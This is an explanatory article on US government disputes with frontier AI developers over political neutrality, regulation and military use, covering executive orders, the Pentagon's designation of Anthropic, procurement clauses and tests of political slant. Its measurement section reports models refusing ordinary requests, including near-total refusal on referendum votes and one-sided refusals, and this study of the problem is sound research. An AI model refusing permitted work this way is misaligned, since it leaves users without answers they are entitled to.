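# Government disputes with frontier AI developers over political neutrality, regulation and military use

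## The parties and the means governments use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any company has reached, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Frontier AI developers train these models and sell them to the public, businesses and governments. Since 2025 the United States government has quarrelled with some of these developers over whether their models favour one political side, what regulation the companies should face, and whether a company may forbid particular military uses of its product. During that time federal agencies have also tested the companies' models for dangerous abilities, mostly by agreement.

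American lawmakers and officials define the frontier either by the computation used to train a model or by what the model can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump used capabilities in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. The two tests can give different results, since a model trained with less computation might still be very good at breaking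 into computer systems.

### Customer, regulator, commander, tester

A government meets a frontier AI developer in four roles, and each role gives it a different means of getting its way.

The government's plainest role is that of customer. A government can attach conditions to what it buys, as Trump did in Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He told agencies to buy only large language models (models that answer users in ordinary language) that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must write these principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaches them and does not fix the breach within a reasonable period, the agency may end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of taking the model out of service. Trump distinguished this from regulation, writing in the order that the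 government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A developer can still sell any model to other customers, although a company that offers one model to all its customers may find it cheaper to build that model to the government's conditions.

A regulator's rules apply whether or not a company sells anything to the state. Governments make these rules through legislation and, within narrower limits, executive orders. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law and that state legislatures have acted in the meantime. Trump responded to the states in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous"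 ones from part of a federal broadband grant.

Military commanders are customers too, but unlike most customers, they seek contract terms that let them decide how to use the product in operations the supplier may never hear about. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes a dispute over such terms between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. When such talks fail, the government can take its business elsewhere or, more harshly, issue an exclusion order, which keeps a supplier's product out of government systems and out of other contractors' government work.

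The government's fourth role is safety tester. Government scientists examine a model for dangerous capabilities, ideally before its release, and they need access that only the developer can give. They usually get it through a voluntary testing agreement. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and by then it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow the department to evaluate models before and after release. Because they are voluntary, a developer that feels ill-treated can stop cooperating, which puts the government in a weaker position as a tester than as a customer or commander.

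A conflict in one role can carry over into another, as when a dispute over military use leads to a purchasing rule for third parties. In February 2026 (the date given in the Romanian daily Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to drop its two limits on military use. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This can affect a company that had no part in the dispute, such as one that uses Claude to write logistics software for the Pentagon. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that such a company may now have to find out where Anthropic's products enter its government work, report this, and stop using them if the Pentagon says so.

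One department's dispute with a developer does not automatically carry over to other departments. In May, two months after the designation, a spokesperson told Axios that the testing partnership with Anthropic was "ongoing", so one department was examining the models of a company that another had shut out.

### The parties

**The White House** sets policy for the executive branch, and its Office of Management and Budget writes the guidance agencies follow when they buy AI. Vice President JD Vance has stressed that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In October 2026, Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).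 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which is tasked with coordinating federal work on AI, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

**The Pentagon** is the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. It buys models and commands their military use. The NSA, which is part of the department, runs the classified benchmark under the June 2026 order, so the department that clashed with Anthropic over contract terms also has a role in testing.

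**The Commerce Department** houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main civilian testing unit, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

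**Congress** alone can turn any of this into federal statute. So far it has been more willing to block proposals than to enact them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

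**The courts** decide whether officials have stayed within the statutes and the Constitution. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company's case went to two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it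 had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

**The main developers** are Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021; OpenAI; Google, with its research arm Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, which makes the chips most of them depend on, often joins them at the White House. The developers do not always oppose the administration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June 2026 order (Fortune, 2026), three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic.

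**Outside evaluators**, who belong to neither a developer nor the government, test models or audit developers. Their role is growing. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

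### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14319 on "woke AI" in federal purchasing | Federal Register |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses to drop its limits on military use | Adevărul |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes | Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer |
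| May 2026 | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with three more companies | Axios |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on frontier models and cybersecurity | Federal Register |
| August 2026 | A California federal court rules one designation unlawful | Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer |
| 25 September 2026 | The Washington appeals court upholds the other designation | ABC News |
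| 29 September 2026 | The White House unveils the accord with six companies | Robles |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and signatories set dates for carrying out the accord | CNA |

### Order, statute, contract and voluntary agreement

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It draws on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give him, and it does not by itself impose a new duty on a private company. Both the 2025 order on "woke AI" and the June 2026 order end by requiring agencies to carry them out consistently with applicable law and within available funding, and by stating that they give nobody a right to sue the government. Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service noted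 in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some of the tasks in Biden's order resemble those that Trump gave agencies in June 2026.

A statute needs the votes of both houses and the president's signature, or a large enough majority to override his veto. It can bind companies directly, and it stands until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. It can also preempt, or override, conflicting state law. For a year the main federal attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has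 proposed that a state law would be implicitly preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission also lacks the power to preempt state law.

Even if Butler is right about the law, an order can still have effects, because the president can tell his officials whom to sue and which grants to withhold. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the challenges. The lawsuits may or may not have caused the change.

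A contract binds everyone who signs it, including the government, and its clauses can require a contractor to impose conditions on its own suppliers. A president who cannot order a company to make its model neutral can still order agencies to ask for a promise of neutrality, which the company gives in return for the sale. A supply chain designation, however, rests on a statute, and the government can impose it without the company's agreement.

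A developer faces no legal penalty for staying out of a voluntary agreement or leaving it. In his June 2026 order, Trump directed officials to design a framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The September accord is looser still. Trump called it morally binding, iDNES.cz reported, and the signatories "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, in the White House's wording. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to the Associated Press. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving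 the accord legal force.

The force of such arrangements is debatable. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the June framework "voluntary in form" but noted that it creates a classified NSA benchmark and a government-run window for reviewing models before release. Developers may also be less free to refuse than they appear. The Congressional Research Service discussed the framework alongside the same administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a step that developers are likely to consider when deciding whether to cooperate.

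The Service also listed ways the scheme could miss dangerous models: large developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem. Companies that do take part have concerns too. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) observed that the government has to share its results with them only "as appropriate", has no deadline for responding, and gives them little room to contest a finding that their model is covered. Outsiders could not check any of this in September because the White House had still not published the framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

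## What political neutrality means in federal purchasing

In Executive Order 14319, Trump told agencies to buy only neutral models, which he defined by two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

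Intent matters a great deal under this wording. A developer that trains a model to praise one party breaks the rule, but it is much less clear that a developer breaks it when a model picks up an unintended political lean from its training text. Unintended slant may be more common. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that language models amplify whichever views appear most often in their data, so training on polarised sources leads to polarised answers.

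Trump gave three examples of what he wanted to stop. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made similar images celebrating people of other races. A third said a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order therefore covers more than accuracy, since only the first example is plainly an error of fact, while the second is unequal treatment of similar requests and the third is a moral judgment.

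### What the budget office asks of vendors

The Office of Management and Budget had to turn these principles into contract terms. Its director issued instructions to agencies on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo covers every large language model an agency buys, whatever the purpose. Agencies need not apply it to models they obtain free under an open-source licence, although they should still check them. The memo also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork.

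An agency must ask every vendor for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, the known risks and the model's test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a channel through which users can report outputs that breach the principles.

An agency can ask for more information if it thinks the planned use calls for it, as it might for a chatbot that answers the public. It can request the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), the content-filtering rules, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought suggested testing with "prompt pairs" on political topics, in which an evaluator compares a model's answers to matching questions from opposite sides. Agencies can also ask what a vendor changed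 to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including American states and foreign countries.

Vought told agencies to avoid, "where practicable", forcing a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. An agency could still ask for the weights if it thought doing without them was impracticable.

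New solicitations had to include the requirements at once. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that breach the principles. They should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and do so before using any option to extend them. Hickok calls this a massive loophole, because most of the large developers already had federal contracts when Vought issued the memo. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office renews it.

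Vought also told agencies to make compliance "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they could end a contract if the vendor refused to correct a breach. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) points out that this wording could also expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple damages, plus a penalty for each invoice that falsely implies compliance. Vought did not mention the charge Trump had ordered for taking a rejected model out of service, and left agencies to write it into their own clauses.

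National security systems, which include many intelligence and military systems, are exempt, but Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The neutrality standard is therefore optional for some of the most consequential uses of a model.

### Accuracy, balance, refusal and disclosure

Neutrality is easy to confuse with other properties, such as accuracy, which depends on whether each statement is true. A model can be accurate and still slanted, for instance if it lists every scandal of one party and omits the other's. It can also be neutral but inaccurate if it invents facts about both parties at the same rate.

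The order does not require balance, in the sense of giving competing viewpoints comparable room. If the evidence on a question overwhelmingly favors one side, an answer that gave each side equal space would mislead the user and be hard to reconcile with the truth-seeking principle.

A model that refused all political questions would favour nobody, but it would be useless to an agency whose work touches on politics. A model can favour one side by refusing only the other side's requests, as Trump's example of the image model shows. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, went further in a draft clause of March 2026. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a model could not refuse any government request because of its vendor's discretionary policies.

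Disclosure can take the place of neutrality. Developers may build in a judgment if it is readily accessible to the user, so a model with an openly stated political outlook could meet that part of the standard. Trump told the budget office to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by publishing a system prompt, specifications or test results. On this reading, the rule is partly a ban on hidden slant. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* similarly interprets Vought's memo as ruling out no particular model and asking vendors only for information about how they build, train and modify theirs.

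Not every agency lets vendors comply by disclosing a slant. The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) bars a model from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". It makes an exception when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, but not when the vendor has disclosed the slant. That part of the clause applies whether or not the developer intended the slant, so an accidental slant that might be acceptable under the order could breach an Energy Department contract.

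### Hard cases

A true answer can help one political party. Saying that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election helps Democrats, and saying that inflation in 2022 reached its highest rate in about forty years helps Republicans. Both answers fairly clearly comply with the order, since a model that reports a well-established fact is not manipulating its response. A model that hedged to avoid offending a party would fail on truth-seeking. The Energy Department's wording is harder to apply because its clause also forbids default responses that "disadvantage" a party, which a true answer can do. The sensible reading is that the clause applies to a pattern of favouritism and not to the political effect of a fact, but a vendor might want written confirmation of that.

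The order permits a model to write one-sided advocacy when a user asks for it. If an official asks for the best case for a higher minimum wage, the model can produce a partisan text because the user prompted the judgment. Neutrality then depends on whether the model would write an equally good case against a higher minimum wage. The order does not explicitly require this symmetry, though the complaint about uneven image refusals implies it. Prompt-pair tests check for such differences, and the next section explains how researchers quantify them.

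The definition is hardest to apply when the parties dispute the facts. The truth-seeking principle calls for a model to acknowledge uncertainty when *reliable* information conflicts, so a politician's denial does not by itself make a matter uncertain. But the order does not appoint anyone to decide which information is reliable.

To study bias in hiring, researchers have sent employers matching job applications under different names. Many of these experiments found fewer replies to applicants with typically Black names, but how much of the gap is due to unconscious bias is disputed. An accurate model would report both the findings and the dispute. Yet Trump's order describes DEI as including the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism in a model's outputs. An official could therefore read a careful summary of the research as ideology, while a vendor could defend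 it as truth-seeking. The order does not rank the two principles, so neither reading would be clearly wrong. In practice the agency would decide, and it answers to the administration, which is a party to the dispute.

### The argument for demanding neutrality

Trump did not lay out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A government, like any buyer, may specify the qualities of what it buys.
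2. Ideological slant makes a model less reliable for public work.
3. Vendors can promise neutrality, and the government can check that they have delivered it.
4. A purchasing condition leaves developers free to sell other models to everyone else.

If all four hold, an agency may demand neutrality without interfering in political debate.

Few critics dispute that governments may set specifications for what they buy. An agency that buys a translation tool can require correct translations. Speech law limits this power, and it matters most for the claim that a neutrality condition doesn't affect what other customers receive.

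The claim that slant makes models unreliable is plausible for some uses and weak for others. Vought noted that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The stronger objection is that the order names only one ideology, DEI, as bias, so a vendor that wants to keep its contract may correct for that kind of slant alone. Defenders can reply that the order's "such as" introduces DEI as an example, that Vought left DEI out when he restated the principle, and that the Energy Department's clause protects every viewpoint. But the same one-sidedness appears outside the order, which weakens this reply. GSA named DEI again in its March draft. In a memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth wrote that DEI and "social ideology" had no place in the department, and called for benchmarks of "model objectivity"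 as a primary criterion for buying AI.

Enforcement raises the same worry. A coalition that includes Hickok's own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the budget office that xAI's model, Grok, was neither objective nor neutral. The coalition cited outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that echoed Holocaust denial. Hickok says the administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. She is a party to this complaint, and a handful of bad outputs does not establish a systematic slant. But Trump's order relied on the same sort of evidence, and an even-handed buyer would presumably have investigated.

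Hickok objects that vendors assess their own compliance. Vought's memo allows agencies to rely on bias tests that the vendor designed, ran and scored, and it sets no minimum level of detail for model cards. Developers can tune a model to do well on a familiar test. Hickok adds that users' complaints go mostly to the vendor, although Vought did require agencies to create a reporting process for their own staff. Some of the later clauses are stricter. The Energy Department can choose the test questions, though the contractor still runs the tests and reports a summary. GSA's March draft let the government run its own tests at any time and keep the benchmarks secret. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to the test, but a vendor could then fail a test of political bias without seeing the questions.

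FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent 'woke AI'* (2025) cites a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". If so, no vendor can meet a contract that demands perfect neutrality. A contract that demands a reasonable effort to reduce slant is more workable, since a buyer can prefer the less slanted of two models even if neither is neutral.

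The claim that the public market is unaffected is the hardest to settle. A vendor can often adjust the government's version through its system prompt and leave the public version alone, but changes made in training carry over to every product built on that model. The order increases the pressure to make changes in training by telling agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, a phrase that covers how a model is made as well as how it behaves in government use.

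Developers can earn almost nothing from the contracts themselves. According to Hickok, xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI had a one-dollar contract. Developers that sell at such prices presumably want something else, such as larger contracts later or good relations with the administration. That gives the government more influence over them than the fees alone would.

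### Government as buyer and as regulator of speech

American law treats the government's demands for neutrality very differently depending on whether it is acting as a customer or a lawmaker. The First Amendment almost always bars the government from punishing private speech for its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. A law requiring every chatbot sold in America to be politically neutral would conflict with this principle, at least if a model's answers count as its developer's speech, which the Supreme Court has not settled.

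A government has much more freedom when it spends its own money than when it regulates. When an agency puts a chatbot on its website, the answers are arguably the government's own speech, and the First Amendment does not require a government to be neutral in its own speech. The Supreme Court has also let the government restrict what others say within a programme it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it upheld a rule against abortion counselling in federally funded family-planning projects. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it accepted a vague "decency" criterion for arts grants, partly because imprecise standards do less harm when the government is a patron than when it threatens punishment. But it warned that subsidies aimed at suppressing disfavoured ideas would be a different case.

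This freedom is limited roughly to the funded programme. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The condition dictated what the groups professed as organisations, including in work they paid for themselves.

These cases concerned grants, not software purchases, so they apply to AI contracts only by analogy. They suggest that an agency has a strong legal position when it specifies how the model it receives must behave, and a much weaker one if it also requires the developer to make its public chatbot neutral or to renounce DEI as a company. The clauses mostly keep to the first kind of requirement. The Energy Department's covers systems "provided under this Contract", and GSA's March draft provided for tests of the model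 as configured for government users. Vought's memo excluded any regulation of AI use outside the agencies. The phrase "developed in accordance with" is the most likely target of a legal challenge. A supplier that loses business because of its own public statements would have a separate retaliation claim, which a later section covers.

### How agencies applied the standard in 2026

The most important purchasing clause of the year became much less ambitious as GSA revised it. The March draft appeared five days before Vought's deadline and repeated both principles. The second version, published on 17 June, kept them. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that this version also added written notice and a chance to correct a breach before termination, and capped decommissioning costs. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The final clause,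 issued on 28 September, replaced the principles with a single duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

The ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" is gone, but FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time.

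| Text | Names DEI as bias | Permitted slant | Consequence of an uncorrected breach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Yes | On request, or if accessible to the user | Termination; vendor pays decommissioning costs | Federal Register |
| Memo M-26-04, December 2025 | No | On request, or if accessible to the user | Termination for default | Vought |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | No exception stated | Suspension or termination; vendor pays reasonable decommissioning costs | GSA |
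| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No | On request | Withheld payment, suspension, a poor performance record or termination | Department of Energy |
| GSA final clause, September 2026 | No | No separate neutrality duty | Suspension or termination; decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order | FedScoop |

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, saying the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call any content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with a vendor on that basis. GSA also kept a provision requiring vendors to document, on request, their testing against the Unbiased AI Principles, although the clause no longer lists those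 principles. It is debatable whether this satisfies Trump's order, which says each contract should require compliance with both principles.

The GSA clause took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it applies to new GSA solicitations where a language model is a material feature of the purchase, and that a formal rulemaking will follow.

Other departments kept the original standard. The Energy Department's clause has been in force since 8 May, and contractors must include it in their subcontracts. The department left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because it had not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

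The Pentagon followed on 20 October with template contract language for its buyers. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to breach the principles. Compliance with the guidance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors. *Governance as a “Blocker”* makes a similar complaint about Hegseth's earlier "model objectivity" criterion, which it criticises as undefined. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) could not establish how the October guidance treats national security systems.

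No vendor is publicly known to have lost a federal contract for failing the neutrality standard. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok wrote in late March that the administration had not imposed any. GSA did end an agreement that had made Claude available to all three branches of government. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026), GSA did so amid the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on military use.

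## How political slant in models is measured

To reject a model for breaching the neutrality standard, an agency needs evidence that the model is slanted. Vought's memo suggests testing with prompt pairs but doesn't set a limit on how much the answers may differ. Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's push for AI "free from ideological bias" offered no guidance on how to define or measure such bias. Researchers and developers have made their own tests, which often give conflicting results.

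### Political questionnaires

A researcher can give a model a political quiz written for people and plot the result. The popular Political Compass Test asks the taker to agree or disagree with a series of propositions and calculates a position on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (authoritarian to libertarian). *Framing the Narrative* (2026) has models answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and reverses the scores of some items so that a high number always indicates the same side.

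Quizzes are quick and produce scores that are easy to compare, but the scores are unreliable. Some models tend to agree with whatever statement they see. The Compass's scoring key isn't public, so *The Hidden Bias* (2025) used human annotators and several models to work out which way each proposition counts. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the listed answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and rewording a proposition could also change the answer. A score near the centre may come from a moderate model or, as *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesises, from a small model that barely responds to the content of the questions.

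Quiz answers may also fail to predict what a model does with a real decision. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire on policy proposals, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. He scored "no" as 0, "rather no" as 25, "rather yes" as 75 and "yes" as 100, and then calculated how closely each model agreed with each party:

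Agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − member's answer)² ÷ 100²)

If one answer is "yes" and the other is "rather yes", the score for that question drops by 6.25 points, and if they are "yes" and "no", it drops by the full 100. All 66 models were to the left of the parliament's centre, and they generally agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing ones.

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 federal referenda and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, so he left it out of the comparison. Most of the other eight agreed most with centrist parties. On the questionnaire, models agreed less with parties further to the right (an average correlation of −0.77), but on the referenda the correlation was +0.34. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

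This result has weaknesses. Barmettler notes that part of the change comes from offering two answers instead of four. The referenda were also public events, so some models may have learned the results in training. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48. But the exercise found a kind of slant that a left-right scale would miss. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 referenda and Mistral's model on 40. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which Barmettler interprets as aversion to change. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) also uses real decisions, comparing models' voting predictions with how parliaments voted.

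### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt test checks whether a chatbot writes and explains things equally well for both political sides. These tasks are closer to ordinary use than a quiz, which few people ask a chatbot to fill in. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair were for the same kind of task on the same topic, but from opposing perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Tasks ranged from persuasive essays to jokes.

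Another model then judges whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence (even-handedness), whether they acknowledge the other side (opposing perspectives), and whether the tested model declined the request (refusals). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models ranked differently on the other two measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%, but Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Grok 4 almost none.

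OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a related design. OpenAI wrote five versions of each question, running from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative, for about 500 prompts on 100 topics. A grader model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It penalises an answer for:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
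- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several are legitimate;
- refusing without a valid reason.

The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All of the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and were least objective on strongly charged liberal prompts.

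Anthropic compares two answers with each other, while OpenAI compares each answer with a standard. OpenAI's method could miss some unequal treatment that Anthropic's would catch, because an essay can look fair by itself and still be much weaker than the one the model writes for the other side.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and code, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. The estimate therefore does not measure how often political answers show bias, which a buyer would want to know.

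### How refusals distort the score

A model that refuses nearly everything can score well on a paired-prompt test. In a hypothetical test of 100 pairs (200 requests), Model A refuses both requests in 70 pairs, answers both equally well in 20, and answers only one in the remaining 10. Model B answers every request usefully, but in 20 pairs one answer is clearly better than the other.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
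|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both requests get the same treatment | 90% | 80% |
| Pairs in which both get an equally good answer | 20% | 80% |
| Requests that get a useful answer | 25% | 100% |

Model A ranks first if the grader rewards equal treatment, even though it gives three quarters of its users no answer, but it scores badly if the grader requires a good answer to both requests. Neither score shows which side the model favors, because both would be the same whether its ten one-sided refusals all affected conservatives or were split evenly between the two sides.

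Anthropic's criterion requires helpful answers to both prompts, so Model A should fail it. But a grader can apply it loosely. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and its grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

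One-sided refusals also affect the results in *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares how models treat different countries in matching political scenarios. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Their bias scores fell substantially when the researchers excluded these pairs and those with refusals. A single bias score can therefore reflect both unequal analysis and unequal willingness to answer.

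### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

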